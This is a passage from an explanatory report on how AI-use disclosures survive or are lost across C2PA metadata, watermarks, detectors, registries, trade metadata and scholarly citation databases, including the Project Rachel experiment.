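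A platform may instead read the data and show users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA's development, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can also keep the manifest without displaying a label. In that case, only people who have a browser extension or open the file in a validator will see the disclosure, but it can still be passed on to the next site.

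| | Manifest kept in the file | Manifest removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Label shown** | Readers see the disclosure and can pass it on | Readers see the disclosure on that platform only |
| **No label shown** | Only people who check the file find the disclosure | The disclosure is lost |

The Washington Post's test of a Sora video, described earlier, checked for both. Seven of the eight platforms belong in the bottom right cell of the table, and YouTube, which put a notice in its video description, belongs in the cell just above. Yet Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of the platforms, were already on C2PA's steering committee, and The Washington Post notes that TikTok and LinkedIn had announced in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video.

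The reporters also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor C2PA metadata, so a video from an app built on it might have had no disclosure for a platform to keep.

### What the audits of platform labels found

Indicator ran two broader audits of platform labels, though their percentages do not show how many files kept their manifests. In the first, in 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

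By the second audit, in March 2026, Pinterest's labeling rate had risen from 55% to 67%, and only Instagram had not improved. Google was also adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Indicator reports that whether an item received a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it. The two audits used different sets of images and videos, which may explain part of the change.

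Breaking the results down by AI company explains many of the missing labels. OpenAI and Google put the digital source type in a signed manifest, while Meta puts it in the plain photo metadata. IPTC worked out from the audit which kinds of metadata three of the platforms seemed to read.

| Platform | Signed C2PA manifest | Plain digital source type |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | No | Yes |
| LinkedIn | Yes | No |
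| Pinterest | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes |

LinkedIn therefore missed everything from Meta. Pinterest missed Google's content because Google used a more complex form of the C2PA record. The two platforms had the same overall score but missed different content. TikTok and YouTube also failed to recognise Meta's images, which suggests they ignored the plain field too.

IPTC recommends that AI companies use both signed metadata and a plain metadata field. The plain field is easier to preserve when a website resizes an image because it has no hash. Software can copy it unchanged into the new file, and it will be as readable as before. Anyone can edit the plain field, but that matters less for an honest disclosure that only has to survive routine handling. However, adding it does little to help with the many image programs that discard both kinds of metadata.

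### How many images on the web have a manifest

IPTC also runs Metawatch, a program that downloads images from websites, mainly those of news organisations, and checks them for manifests. By 1 July 2026 it had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), up from four images in mid-May, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, where IPTC signs the pictures in its blog posts. The other 11 came from seven news sites, including The Astana Times in Kazakhstan and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal.

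Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One had a genuine signature, but its hash no longer matched the image. IPTC says this usually happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image. The same mismatch occurs in the resizing example, where the manifest is copied unchanged. The last manifest had an expired certificate.

The 0.22% figure does not measure how often manifests survive publication. Most of the 6,845 images probably never had a manifest, because few cameras and newsroom systems add them, and Metawatch cannot detect whether an image had one before publication. The crawl also does not show how many of the 15 images with manifests were AI-generated, because the program does not yet read individual assertions. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, Adobe three and the design company Canva two.

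IPTC hopes that people will eventually treat content without C2PA metadata as less trustworthy. As long as only about one image in 450 has a C2PA manifest, doing so would cast doubt on nearly every genuine photograph in the news.

### The security critique

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in April 2026, describing it as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The researchers, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor, studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of C2PA's programme for certifying products. They concluded that C2PA did not reliably detect tampering with the manifest or changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers, which are its two stated security goals. It also missed three further goals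 that they consider essential: validators should agree with one another, the signing time should be reliable, and any change anywhere in the file should be detectable.

Several problems concern dishonest signers or attackers. For example, validators do not have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. After a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image as its own photo, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone without causing an error, because the phone had left location data out of the hash.

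Two of the findings matter even when everyone is honest. Conforming validators sometimes gave contradictory results for the same file, including on whether AI had generated it, so a correctly signed disclosure could appear in one tool and not in another. Manifests can also stop validating with age. Golaszewski and colleagues cite an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates, although the file had not changed. According to C2PA's specification, a manifest with a trusted timestamp can remain verifiable indefinitely, because the timestamp shows that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. A publisher who wants a disclosure to last should therefore choose a tool that adds a trusted timestamp.

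The researchers report that version 2.3 of C2PA and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. IPTC, which supports the standard, says that recent versions have fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That answers only part of the critique. The researchers objected that the signed data did not refer to the timestamps, and requiring a timestamp does not by itself fix that. IPTC's answer also does not address revocation or disagreement between validators.

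The two sides differ most over certification. C2PA's conformance programme, launched in June 2025, lists products that have passed an assessment, and had approved 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. C2PA describes approval as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group Adobe founded to promote the technology, goes further and claims that the programme ensures consistent behaviour across tools. The researchers say certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not involve examining how the products work or their source code. The contradictory results from conforming validators are direct evidence against the claim of consistency, though the researchers studied an early version of the programme and later rules may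 be stricter.

Certification would not guarantee that a disclosure reaches readers, because an unapproved website can strip it from a file that an approved image generator signed correctly. C2PA's guidance advises buyers to ask vendors for a demonstration in the buyer's own workflow, from creation to publication. The editor could test the tide mill drawing by publishing it, downloading the copy that readers receive and opening that copy in a validator.

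## Recovering a lost disclosure from watermarks and registries

When a social media platform resizes the tide mill drawing and drops its manifest, the AI company may still have a copy of the manifest. Software can find that copy if something in the picture leads back to it.

### From a stripped copy back to the record

The AI company has to prepare for this before it delivers the drawing. It puts an identifier, such as a long number, into the picture as a watermark. It then signs the manifest as usual and stores a copy in a registry under that number, perhaps with a fingerprint of the picture. Recovery takes four steps:

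1. Software reads the watermark from the resized copy or computes the copy's fingerprint.
2. It sends the identifier or fingerprint to the registry.
3. The registry returns the manifest stored under the matching entry.
4. The software checks the manifest's signature, compares the manifest with the copy and shows the reader the AI disclosure.

C2PA calls the link between a picture and its stored manifest a *soft binding*, and the exact hash inside a manifest a *hard binding*. Because a soft binding tolerates resizing and compression, it can't show that the picture is unchanged since the company signed it.

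C2PA publishes a standard way to query these registries but does not run a shared one. The company that signs the manifest, or a service it pays, has to store the record and keep it online for as long as copies circulate. Young and colleagues write that the industry still needs to study how to run these stores, including whether to combine them into one central collection. Without one, software that finds a stripped image has to identify which registry to query.

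Someone also has to make the query. A platform could do it at upload, a browser could do it when a page loads, or a reader could submit the picture to a checking tool. Readers, who see no label, are the least likely to do so. Suppose that the watermark survives in 90% of copies, the registry has a record for 95% of those, and software checks 10% of copies. The share of copies whose disclosure reaches a reader is

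0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.086,

or about 9%. A perfect watermark would raise that only to 9.5%, while checking every copy would raise it to about 86%.

Some watermarks contain no identifier, so software can't use them to find a manifest, but detecting one still shows that AI was involved. In iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, a reviewer submitted a ChatGPT portrait to OpenAI's checker, which found no Content Credentials but identified the portrait as OpenAI's from its watermark.

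### Watermarks and fingerprints in pictures

An image watermark spreads a faint pattern across the picture. In a simple version, a secret key divides the pixels into two groups, and the software makes one group slightly brighter and the other slightly darker. A program with the key adds up the brightness of each group and compares the totals.

This works because small changes add up faster than chance variation does. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, the watermark shifts each by one step of brightness, and brightness otherwise varies randomly by about 20 steps. The watermark moves the difference between the totals by 1,000,000 steps, while chance typically moves it by 20 × √1,000,000 = 20,000. Real pictures are less random than this, and compression blurs the pattern, but a 50-fold difference leaves a wide margin. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses trained neural networks instead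 of a fixed rule like this one.

An image watermark is a pattern made by adjusting the image's shades. Young and colleagues point out that there are no robust techniques for pictures in pure black and white, so an engraving-style drawing of the tide mill would be a poor candidate for a watermark.

A perceptual fingerprint requires no change to the picture. A simple one shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. The 800-pixel copy of the drawing produces nearly the same 64 digits as the 2,400-pixel original. An unrelated picture with a dark building on the left and a bright sky above it might also produce nearly the same digits, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. To make that practical, the registry has to store a small preview of every picture as well as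 its fingerprint, which costs more. Video costs even more because the registry may need fingerprints of each frame and of the soundtrack.

### Which combinations Microsoft trusts

In their study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could find if an AI company used signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They identified 60 combinations of results, including those that attacks or errors could produce. Twenty justified high confidence, and all of those fit one of the first two rows below.

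| What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash differs | Low |
| A fingerprint match only | Lowest |

High confidence always requires an exact hash match, because only the hash can show that a copy matches the file the company signed. The researchers recommend that AI companies combine signed metadata with a watermark that can recover it. They would keep fingerprints mainly for investigators who examine important cases by hand.

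By this standard, the resized tide mill drawing falls into the third row. Its watermark leads to the right manifest, but that manifest contains the hash of the larger file. High-confidence recovery works only when a copy has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged, and many platforms re-encode pictures.

Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and clearly distinguish any others they show. That makes sense for someone deciding whether a photo of a disaster is real, but it is too strict for honest AI disclosures because it would hide many that the watermark had recovered. A tool could instead display the original's preview with a notice such as "This appears to be an altered copy of an image labelled AI-generated". The reader would then learn about the AI origin without the tool vouching for the copy.

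Showing a watermark result without its manifest can also mislead. The researchers describe someone making a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, which correctly adds a manifest and a watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark may report the photograph as AI-generated, while one that recovers the manifest can show the original and mark the edited area. The researchers present such an edit as a way to discredit a real photograph, but a photographer who used AI to erase a speck of dust would face the same problem.

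The study leaves out text, partly because text watermarks may produce too many errors.

### Why text holds a watermark poorly

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* introduced a text watermark called textGrain. According to OpenAI, the method prepares several adjusted versions of the model's odds for the next word. Each version favours different words, but on average they match the original odds. A secret key selects a version, and the model picks a word at random using that version's odds.

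For example, suppose a model writing about tide mills is equally likely to write that the gate "shuts" or "closes". The watermark raises the chance of "shuts" to 70% in some places and the chance of "closes" to 70% in others, so neither word becomes more common over many sentences. A detector with the key can identify which word was made more likely each time and count how often it appeared.

In a watermarked passage with 100 such choices, the favoured word appears about 70 times. In unwatermarked text it would appear about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, so the watermarked count is four standard deviations above chance and easy to detect. With only 25 choices, the expected counts are 17.5 and 12.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The difference is then two standard deviations, but a detector set to flag 1% of unwatermarked passages needs about 2.3. A short paragraph can therefore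 go undetected even if its watermark is intact.

Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 100-choice passage, the favoured word appears about 60 times, again only twice the typical variation above chance. Losing half of the marked words weakens the signal as much as cutting the passage to a quarter of its length.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved a general version of this for long texts. They call the fraction of words that keep the watermark ε. They measure the room for choice as Δ, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely next word. In the basic version of textGrain, with a fixed number of adjusted odds, reliable detection in a text of *n* words or word pieces requires roughly

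ε × Δ > 1/√n.

If the subject leaves half as much room for choice, textGrain needs about four times as much text. An older method, Gumbel-max, needs only about twice as much with the best possible detector. However, OpenAI reports that in its own tests textGrain identified at least as much watermarked text as SynthID's text version. These findings are compatible because the first comes from a proof about the limits of detection in very long texts, which compares textGrain with methods other than SynthID.

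OpenAI's tests found that its text watermark was harder to detect in shorter or edited passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. The rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed.

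That drop seems large for an edit that leaves three-quarters of the words unchanged. One likely reason is that watermarks of this kind use the key and the preceding words to set the odds for each new word, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the unedited words just after it. If the odds depend on the three preceding words and someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of positions keep a usable signal. The text would have to be about ten times as long to make up for the loss.

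Detection also varies by language. In a test of all 24 official EU languages, using translations of the same 500 prompts, OpenAI detected 69% of Spanish texts but 42% of Romanian ones. The company then strengthened the watermark for languages with detection rates below 60%.

A person who translates a watermarked text removes the watermark completely. When Claude translates an article, it adds a watermark, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that proofreading or formatting by Claude can also trigger a detection. Anthropic expects this to be less common, since a light proofread changes few words and may leave too little signal to detect. The watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, so an author who wants readers to know must tell them in words.

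### Who can read the marks

A watermark discloses nothing to a reader who has no detector. Access varies by company and type of content.

| Watermark | What has it | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID | Text, images, audio and video from Google's AI tools | Anyone with the Gemini app, for images and video |
| SynthID in OpenAI's content | Images and audio | Anyone, through a public web page |
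| OpenAI's textGrain | ChatGPT text in the EU, and text from business customers who turn it on | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Claude's text watermark | Text from supported Claude models worldwide | Approved groups such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses |

More than one company now uses SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company would add the watermark to images alongside C2PA metadata, and audio followed in July. OpenAI's public verification page also checks PDFs, but only for signed metadata. The page reports only signals associated with OpenAI, so someone with an image of unknown origin may have to try several companies' tools.

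Google's AI-generated images have also had a visible mark, which anyone can recognise without a detector. In August 2026 Google decided to let users remove it, while keeping the invisible SynthID mark. If the visible mark is removed, readers depend on a platform or checking tool to find the disclosure.

Anthropic announced its text watermark the same month. Claude models launched since 2 August have it from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. It warns that the mark may be unreliable in several older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so a ChatGPT article about tide mills could have a watermark if someone generated it in Dublin but not in London.

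Neither company offers a text detector to the general public. Anthropic has a free public checker, but it only reads signed metadata in files. Its text detector is open to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output, so a site that scrapes other people's articles would not qualify. Readers of the copied tide mill article cannot run the test either, so the watermark may survive every copy without any reader learning that the text came from an AI.

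Text watermarks of this kind also don't identify a particular record. Anthropic says its mark contains no information about the user, organisation or conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found the mark. This protects privacy but prevents a detector from recovering the original article or its editor's disclosure.

### When most flags are wrong

Wider access would create another problem. Suppose an aggregator checks one million articles, of which 1% are by AI. Its detector finds 90% of the AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It would then flag 9,000 AI articles and 9,900 human ones.

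| | Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| By AI | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| By people | 990,000 | 9,900 |

The detector flags 18,900 articles, but people wrote 9,900 of them (52%). Human articles outnumber AI ones by 99 to 1, so even its low error rate produces more false flags than true ones. If the aggregator labelled every flagged article "AI-generated", it would mislabel thousands of human-written articles.

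The same detector is much more useful where AI text is common. If half of the million articles are by AI, it correctly flags 450,000 of them and wrongly flags 5,000 human ones, so only about 1% of its flags are wrong. Lowering the false-positive rate also helps. At the original 1% share of AI articles, a rate of 0.1% would produce 990 false flags instead of 9,900. But a stricter threshold misses more AI text, especially short passages.

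OpenAI's figures show how editing makes this worse. Suppose all 10,000 AI articles carried OpenAI's watermark and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human articles. If it caught 80% of the AI articles, its rate for 200-token psychology passages, 55% of its flags would be wrong. If it caught only 17%, its rate for edited text, 85% would be wrong. Rijo reports that OpenAI cited both missed watermarks and false positives as its reason for keeping the text detector off the public web.

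A registry lookup can be more reliable than a bare flag because it returns a record to compare with the copy. If a fingerprint wrongly matches the tide mill drawing to a picture of a barn, a person can see the error at once. An aggregator that has only a flag should look for the publisher's own disclosure before adding a label.

### Matching passages to known sources

An exact-text search can also trace a passage to its source without a watermark, because a long sentence rarely appears twice by chance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes building this search into the places where people read. A reader would highlight a passage and click "learn more about this text" to see any watermark or metadata result and other web pages that contain exactly the same words. The policy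 memo recommends that NIST write guidance for platforms on how to offer this feature.

The method suits the scraped tide mill article. The copy has all the original words, so a search for one paragraph could find the history website, where the footer discloses the AI origin. The search doesn't need the scraper's cooperation, and search engines can already look for exact phrases. But the reader has to be curious enough to click through and scroll to the footer. A tool that extracted the original's disclosure and displayed it beside the match would make this unnecessary. The search fails if the original page has gone offline or the copy is worded differently, as a chatbot's summary would be.

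In an optional part of the proposal, AI companies would let search engines index conversations from their free services, showing the AI's answers but not the user's questions. A match would appear at the top of the results with a label such as "ChatGPT Record". The memo estimates that ChatGPT's 200 million weekly users at the time would produce billions of conversations a year, which it considers manageable for existing search engines.

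The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists five approaches, including logging, in which an AI company keeps a record of its models' output to compare text against later. The memo's option would in effect make those logs public, which could seriously compromise users' privacy. The memo suggests removing personal details and shuffling the answers, but acknowledges that someone might still identify the user. Letting users opt out would protect them better but leave more gaps in the index.

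A match also doesn't show who wrote the words first. A historian might ask a chatbot to correct an article's punctuation before publication. The chatbot returns the article almost unchanged, and the index stores that answer. A reader who later searches for a sentence finds a "ChatGPT Record" dated before the article appeared, although the historian wrote every word. For an honest disclosure, a match to the publisher's page is better evidence, because the publisher can explain there what the AI did.

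### Records in the book and music trades

Shops and libraries already look up books by ISBN, which identifies an edition, and recordings by ISRC, which identifies a recording. Looking up an identifier gives an exact match, so it avoids the false flags of a statistical detector. Whether the buyer learns about AI use depends on who fills in the record and what the shop displays.

| System | Place for AI use | Who fills it in | Do buyers see it? |
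|---|---|---|---|
| ONIX, for books | Codes for AI contributors and synthetic voices | Publisher | Only if the retailer displays it |
| DDEX, for music | Credits for AI vocals, instruments and post-production | Label or distributor | Only if the music service displays it |
| Amazon's self-publishing form | Question about AI-generated text, images and translations | Author or publisher | No |
| Human Authored, for books | Certificate that a person wrote the text | Author | If the book has the logo or they search the register |

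ONIX and DDEX are formats for sending information, and each shop or service keeps its own database of what it receives. A publisher can record an AI narrator correctly in ONIX, but a retailer whose page has no field for that code will sell the audiobook without the disclosure. ONIX's contributor codes also suit an AI that narrated or translated a book better than one that suggested a few plot ideas.

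DDEX has separate credits for AI's role in different parts of a recording, so a song with a human singer and AI-generated drums can be labeled differently from one made entirely by AI. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would display these credits in its app as record labels and distributors supplied them.

Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text, even if they edited it heavily afterwards, but not AI help with text they wrote themselves. It does not show these declarations to customers. To inform them, Amazon would have to add the declaration to the book's sales page. A better watermark or another metadata field would not help them.

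Some schemes certify human authorship instead of disclosing AI use. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its Human Authored certificate in January 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the book, apart from minor AI uses such as spell-checking, and can then use a logo linked to a public register. The certificate relies on the author's word. It gives authors who used no AI a reason to take part. But most books have no certificate because nobody applied for one, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about AI use from a missing certificate.

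## Keeping the disclosure in citation databases

Journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's web page. Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, a non-profit, and send it a short record of each article at the same time. Other databases copy that record, so a disclosure missing from it is likely to be missing from them too.

### From the publisher's file to a bibliography

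Suppose a historian publishes a journal article about tide mills, and the acknowledgements end with the sentence "Claude drafted the second section, which I then revised". The publisher keeps the article, including the acknowledgements, in JATS (Journal Article Tag Suite), a file format that labels each part of an article so that publishers and archives can exchange it.

The publisher's software then copies parts of the file into a Crossref record. Crossref created its first record format in 1999 to hold basic bibliographic information and match citations to DOIs, and has since added other fields. *Crossref metadata statistics* (Van Eck and Waltman, 2025) tracks six of them: references, abstracts, affiliations, funding, licences and ORCIDs (identifiers for individual researchers). The current format has no field for acknowledgements or AI use, so the historian's sentence does not reach Crossref.

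According to DCMI, the organisation behind the Dublin Core metadata standard, the free research catalogue OpenAlex and the academic search engines Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar all use Crossref's records. All three also gather information from elsewhere. Publishers send records of medical articles directly to PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database.

| Step | What it normally copies | The historian's AI statement |
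|---|---|---|
| Publisher's JATS file | The whole article | Kept |
| Crossref | Title, authors, journal, date and DOI, and often the abstract, references, funders and licence | No field |
| OpenAlex | Much of the Crossref record, plus topics and retraction status | No field |
| Semantic Scholar | Title, authors, journal, date, abstract and references, plus its own AI-written summary | No field |
| PubMed | Title, authors, journal, date, abstract, subject headings, grants and conflict-of-interest statement | No field |
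| Google Scholar | The full text for searching, but it shows only the title, authors, source, year and a short extract | Searchable, but seldom visible |
| Reference manager | Citation details and often the abstract | No field, unless the user types a note |

PubMed's handling of conflict-of-interest statements is an encouraging precedent for AI disclosures. Journals usually print these statements at the end of an article, near where many of them put AI statements. PubMed has displayed them under the abstract since 2017, when it created a field for them and publishers began to fill it in.

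Web of Science and Scopus, two large subscription databases, already store the passage in which authors thank their funders, and that passage can include the rest of the acknowledgements. Library Learning Space describes a study of 1,759 papers, indexed in the two databases, whose acknowledgements mentioned ChatGPT. If the historian had thanked a funder in the same paragraph, Web of Science might have stored the AI statement too, filed under funding.

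The reference manager is the last place to keep the disclosure before a citation reaches a bibliography. Programs such as Zotero import an article's details from the publisher's page, Crossref or a citation file that the reader downloads. BibTeX, a common format for these files, has a free-text `note` field that many citation styles print at the end of the reference. A journal could put "Second section drafted by AI" in that field of its citation file, but a reader who imported the article by its DOI would still get the Crossref version, which has no such note.

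### Project Rachel

*Project Rachel* (Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, 2025) examines how these systems treat a paper whose author is an AI. The researchers invented a scholar called Rachel So and published papers under her name, starting on 11 March 2025. They reported 13 papers, though their list of publications contains 16 titles. The papers covered subjects such as AI co-authorship and journals' AI policies, which the researchers chose partly because mistakes there would do less harm than in medicine.

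A script produced the first papers using ScholarQA, a system that summarises research literature. Later papers came from an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and looked up references in Semantic Scholar. Because journals and preprint servers reject AI authors, the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar, which searches public websites for documents that look like academic papers, indexed the papers even though no publisher or preprint server had accepted them. The researchers also set up a Google Scholar profile for Rachel So.

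On 16 August, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, and the researchers declined. The first citation appeared ten days later, in a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden.

Every paper contained a disclosure, a short biography that began "Rachel So is an AI scientist". But "AI scientist" can also mean a scientist who studies AI, and the biography's next sentence makes that reading more natural by describing her focus on AI's effects on science and academic publishing. The biography never states that software wrote the paper, so someone who opened the PDF and read the biography could have thought that Rachel So was a person.

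The name "Rachel So" was a second, deliberately subtle clue, since it is an anagram of "e-scholar". Google Scholar and many citation styles shorten first names to initials, so the anagram is lost in "R. So".

Monperrus and colleagues distinguish *formal transparency*, disclosure within the document, from *practical transparency*, where people recognise the AI origin immediately wherever they see the work. They accept that Project Rachel had formal but not practical transparency. The Google Scholar profile and the citations did not indicate that the author was an AI. They think the student "probably" did not realise this, and they chose not to tell the PeerJ editor while the experiment was running.

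The researchers had considered an explicit name, such as "Rachel AI-Generated", which would have appeared in the search results, the profile and the thesis's bibliography. They rejected it because they expected the stigma attached to AI work to reduce the citations and invitations they wanted to measure. This was reasonable for a study of academic recognition. But the name they chose disclosed almost nothing, so although the databases copied it accurately, the experiment did not test the disclosure most likely to survive.

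Project Rachel covers only one invented author in a narrow field over a few months, with one documented citation and one reviewing invitation. The researchers did not ask the student or the editor what they had read, so the disclosure may have failed because neither opened a paper, because they misread the biography, or because they understood it and did not mind. A second set of papers under an explicit name would have helped separate these explanations. The case does show that an AI author could enter Google Scholar and receive a reviewing invitation without passing any check on whether it was human.

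The researchers recommend metadata that separates human from AI authors. For example, they suggest reserving ORCIDs for people, with stronger identity checks, and possibly creating a separate "AI Author ID". The AI ID would be more useful than the ORCID restriction. Many human authors have no ORCID, so a missing one would not identify an AI, whereas an AI ID would explicitly mark AI authorship in a form that databases could copy. Hajibayova (2025) argues more generally that the meaning of "creator" in metadata standards needs reconsidering, because generative AI can produce content without bearing responsibility for it.

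However, an AI Author ID would not have helped the historian, because Claude is not an author of the tide mill article. Most papers that disclose AI use have only human authors.

### Disclosed and undisclosed AI use

The number of papers with AI disclosures is growing quickly, at least in mathematics. Based on the figures from Epoch AI and Quanta Magazine cited earlier, disclosures rose from 40 per 1,000 new papers in April 2026 to about 500 per 1,000 by late November. A record that leaves out the acknowledgements doesn't show whether a paper has one of these disclosures.

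Other fields and earlier years look very different. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports on a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of the journals had rules about this. Among papers the researchers suspected of using such tools, about one in 40 included a disclosure. A better database would change nothing for most of those papers because they had no disclosure to keep.

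A well-known 2024 study also concerns undisclosed use. As HKUST Library notes, Haider, Söderström and colleagues found more than 130 papers on Google Scholar that GPT models had fabricated. They searched for phrases that chatbots of the time tended to leave behind, such as "as of my last knowledge update". Those papers had no disclosure for Google Scholar to drop, so the study doesn't prove that academic search engines hide AI origin, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. Current models seldom leave such phrases, so the same search today would be a poor measure of how common fabricated papers are. The study still matters here because it found that Google Scholar listed the papers beside ordinary research, as it later did with Rachel So's.

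### Whether current formats can hold an AI statement

Crossref released version 5.5 of its record format, or schema, in July 2026. Feeney (2026), in *Schema 5.5 now available*, describes the main change as better information about contributors. The schema now allows several roles per person instead of one, and it accepts the 14 roles of CRediT, a standard list that includes data curation and "writing: reviewing and editing".

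None of the new roles is for AI. A publisher could now record that the historian wrote the original draft and revised it, but the record would still omit Claude. The publisher could add Claude only as a contributor, which would conflict with the widespread ban on AI authors.

The next major version, 6.0, should be more useful. Crossref's *Building Better Connections*, published in June 2026, announces that it will accept *statements*, which are passages of free text copied from the article, including AI usage disclosures. Crossref's *Metadata updates (for public comment) July 2024* proposed four types of statement, covering funding, acknowledgements, conflicts of interest and data availability, and left room for more. Crossref's 2026 consultation, *Remodeling names and including statements in metadata*, also lists AI usage.

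In the 2024 draft, each statement has a text, a type and a language. The historian's would look something like this:

`<statement type="acknowledgement" xml:lang="en">Claude drafted the second section, which I then revised.</statement>`

Acknowledgements have their own type, so a journal could pass the sentence on even if it had no separate section for AI use. Version 6.0 has not been released yet. Crossref describes an update to its separate grants format as its second and last schema release of 2026.

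JATS can already hold a much more structured disclosure. In April 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis drafted rules for this in Taylor & Francis' *Attribution Metadata and AI Attribution* (2026). They use the "custom metadata" part of JATS 1.4, in which publishers can define their own pairs of names and values. Each entry answers up to five questions:

- `content`: which part of the article the entry is about
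- `source`: who supplied that part, such as the author or an outside company
- `model_id`: which AI model was involved, as exactly as possible
- `ai-use`: what the model did
- `human-review`: who checked the result, with "none" as a permitted answer

The draft is mainly for image descriptions, which screen readers read aloud to blind users. In one example, a contractor used Claude Opus 4.6 to describe a bar chart, and the article's author reviewed the description. But Taylor & Francis allows the same entries for any part of an article, so the historian's publisher could attach one to the second section.

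Because the entry is custom, another publisher's software can store it without having any rule for interpreting it, and Crossref has no field to receive it. Shared rules would fix this, and a JATS group called JATS4R writes such rules. NISO, the American standards organisation that oversees JATS and CRediT, lists JATS4R projects on funding, retractions and article versions in its overview *Working Group Connection, April 2026* (2026), but none on AI disclosure. NISO's (2026) report on its 2026 conference lists AI disclosure standards among participants' suggestions for future work.

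Changes at Crossref will not directly help the mathematics preprints that Epoch AI counted, because arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, DataCite. The arXiv page for *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) is typical. It has a DataCite DOI, links to Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and a button that exports a BibTeX citation. arXiv also has an optional "Comments" line, where authors usually give the number of pages and figures. An author could already write "Section 2 drafted by Claude" there, and visitors would see it below the abstract, but the exported citation would omit it.

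### What would go in the new field

A Crossref field for AI statements will work best if each article has a single passage to copy into it. Journals and conferences differ on where the disclosure goes. The medical journal *JAMA* requires it in the acknowledgements, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). ICLR, a machine learning conference, requires a dedicated section in the paper and asks for some of the same information in the submission form.

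An international group is trying to agree on one standard for disclosing AI use in research articles. Its second consultation ran from July to October 2026. The reading for that consultation, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), sets out two options. Authors could describe AI use wherever it is relevant, for example in the methods section or a figure caption, as they would any other tool, or they could put it all in a separate statement.

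Descriptions scattered through the text keep the context but are harder to find and compare. A separate statement is easier for people and software to find, but it may encourage box-ticking and treats AI as uniquely suspect. The consultation also let respondents choose both. A separate statement is clearly better for getting a disclosure into other databases, because the publisher can copy it whole. Software would struggle to collect scattered phrases from a methods section, and a person would have to be paid to do it.

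The group also asked whether journals should require an AI statement from everyone, including authors who used no AI. This would settle what a missing statement means, which is currently unclear. But if every article has a statement, a search engine that labels any article with one as "AI-assisted" will label them all. The software has to distinguish "Claude drafted the second section" from "The authors did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure", and a free-text field does not mark that difference.

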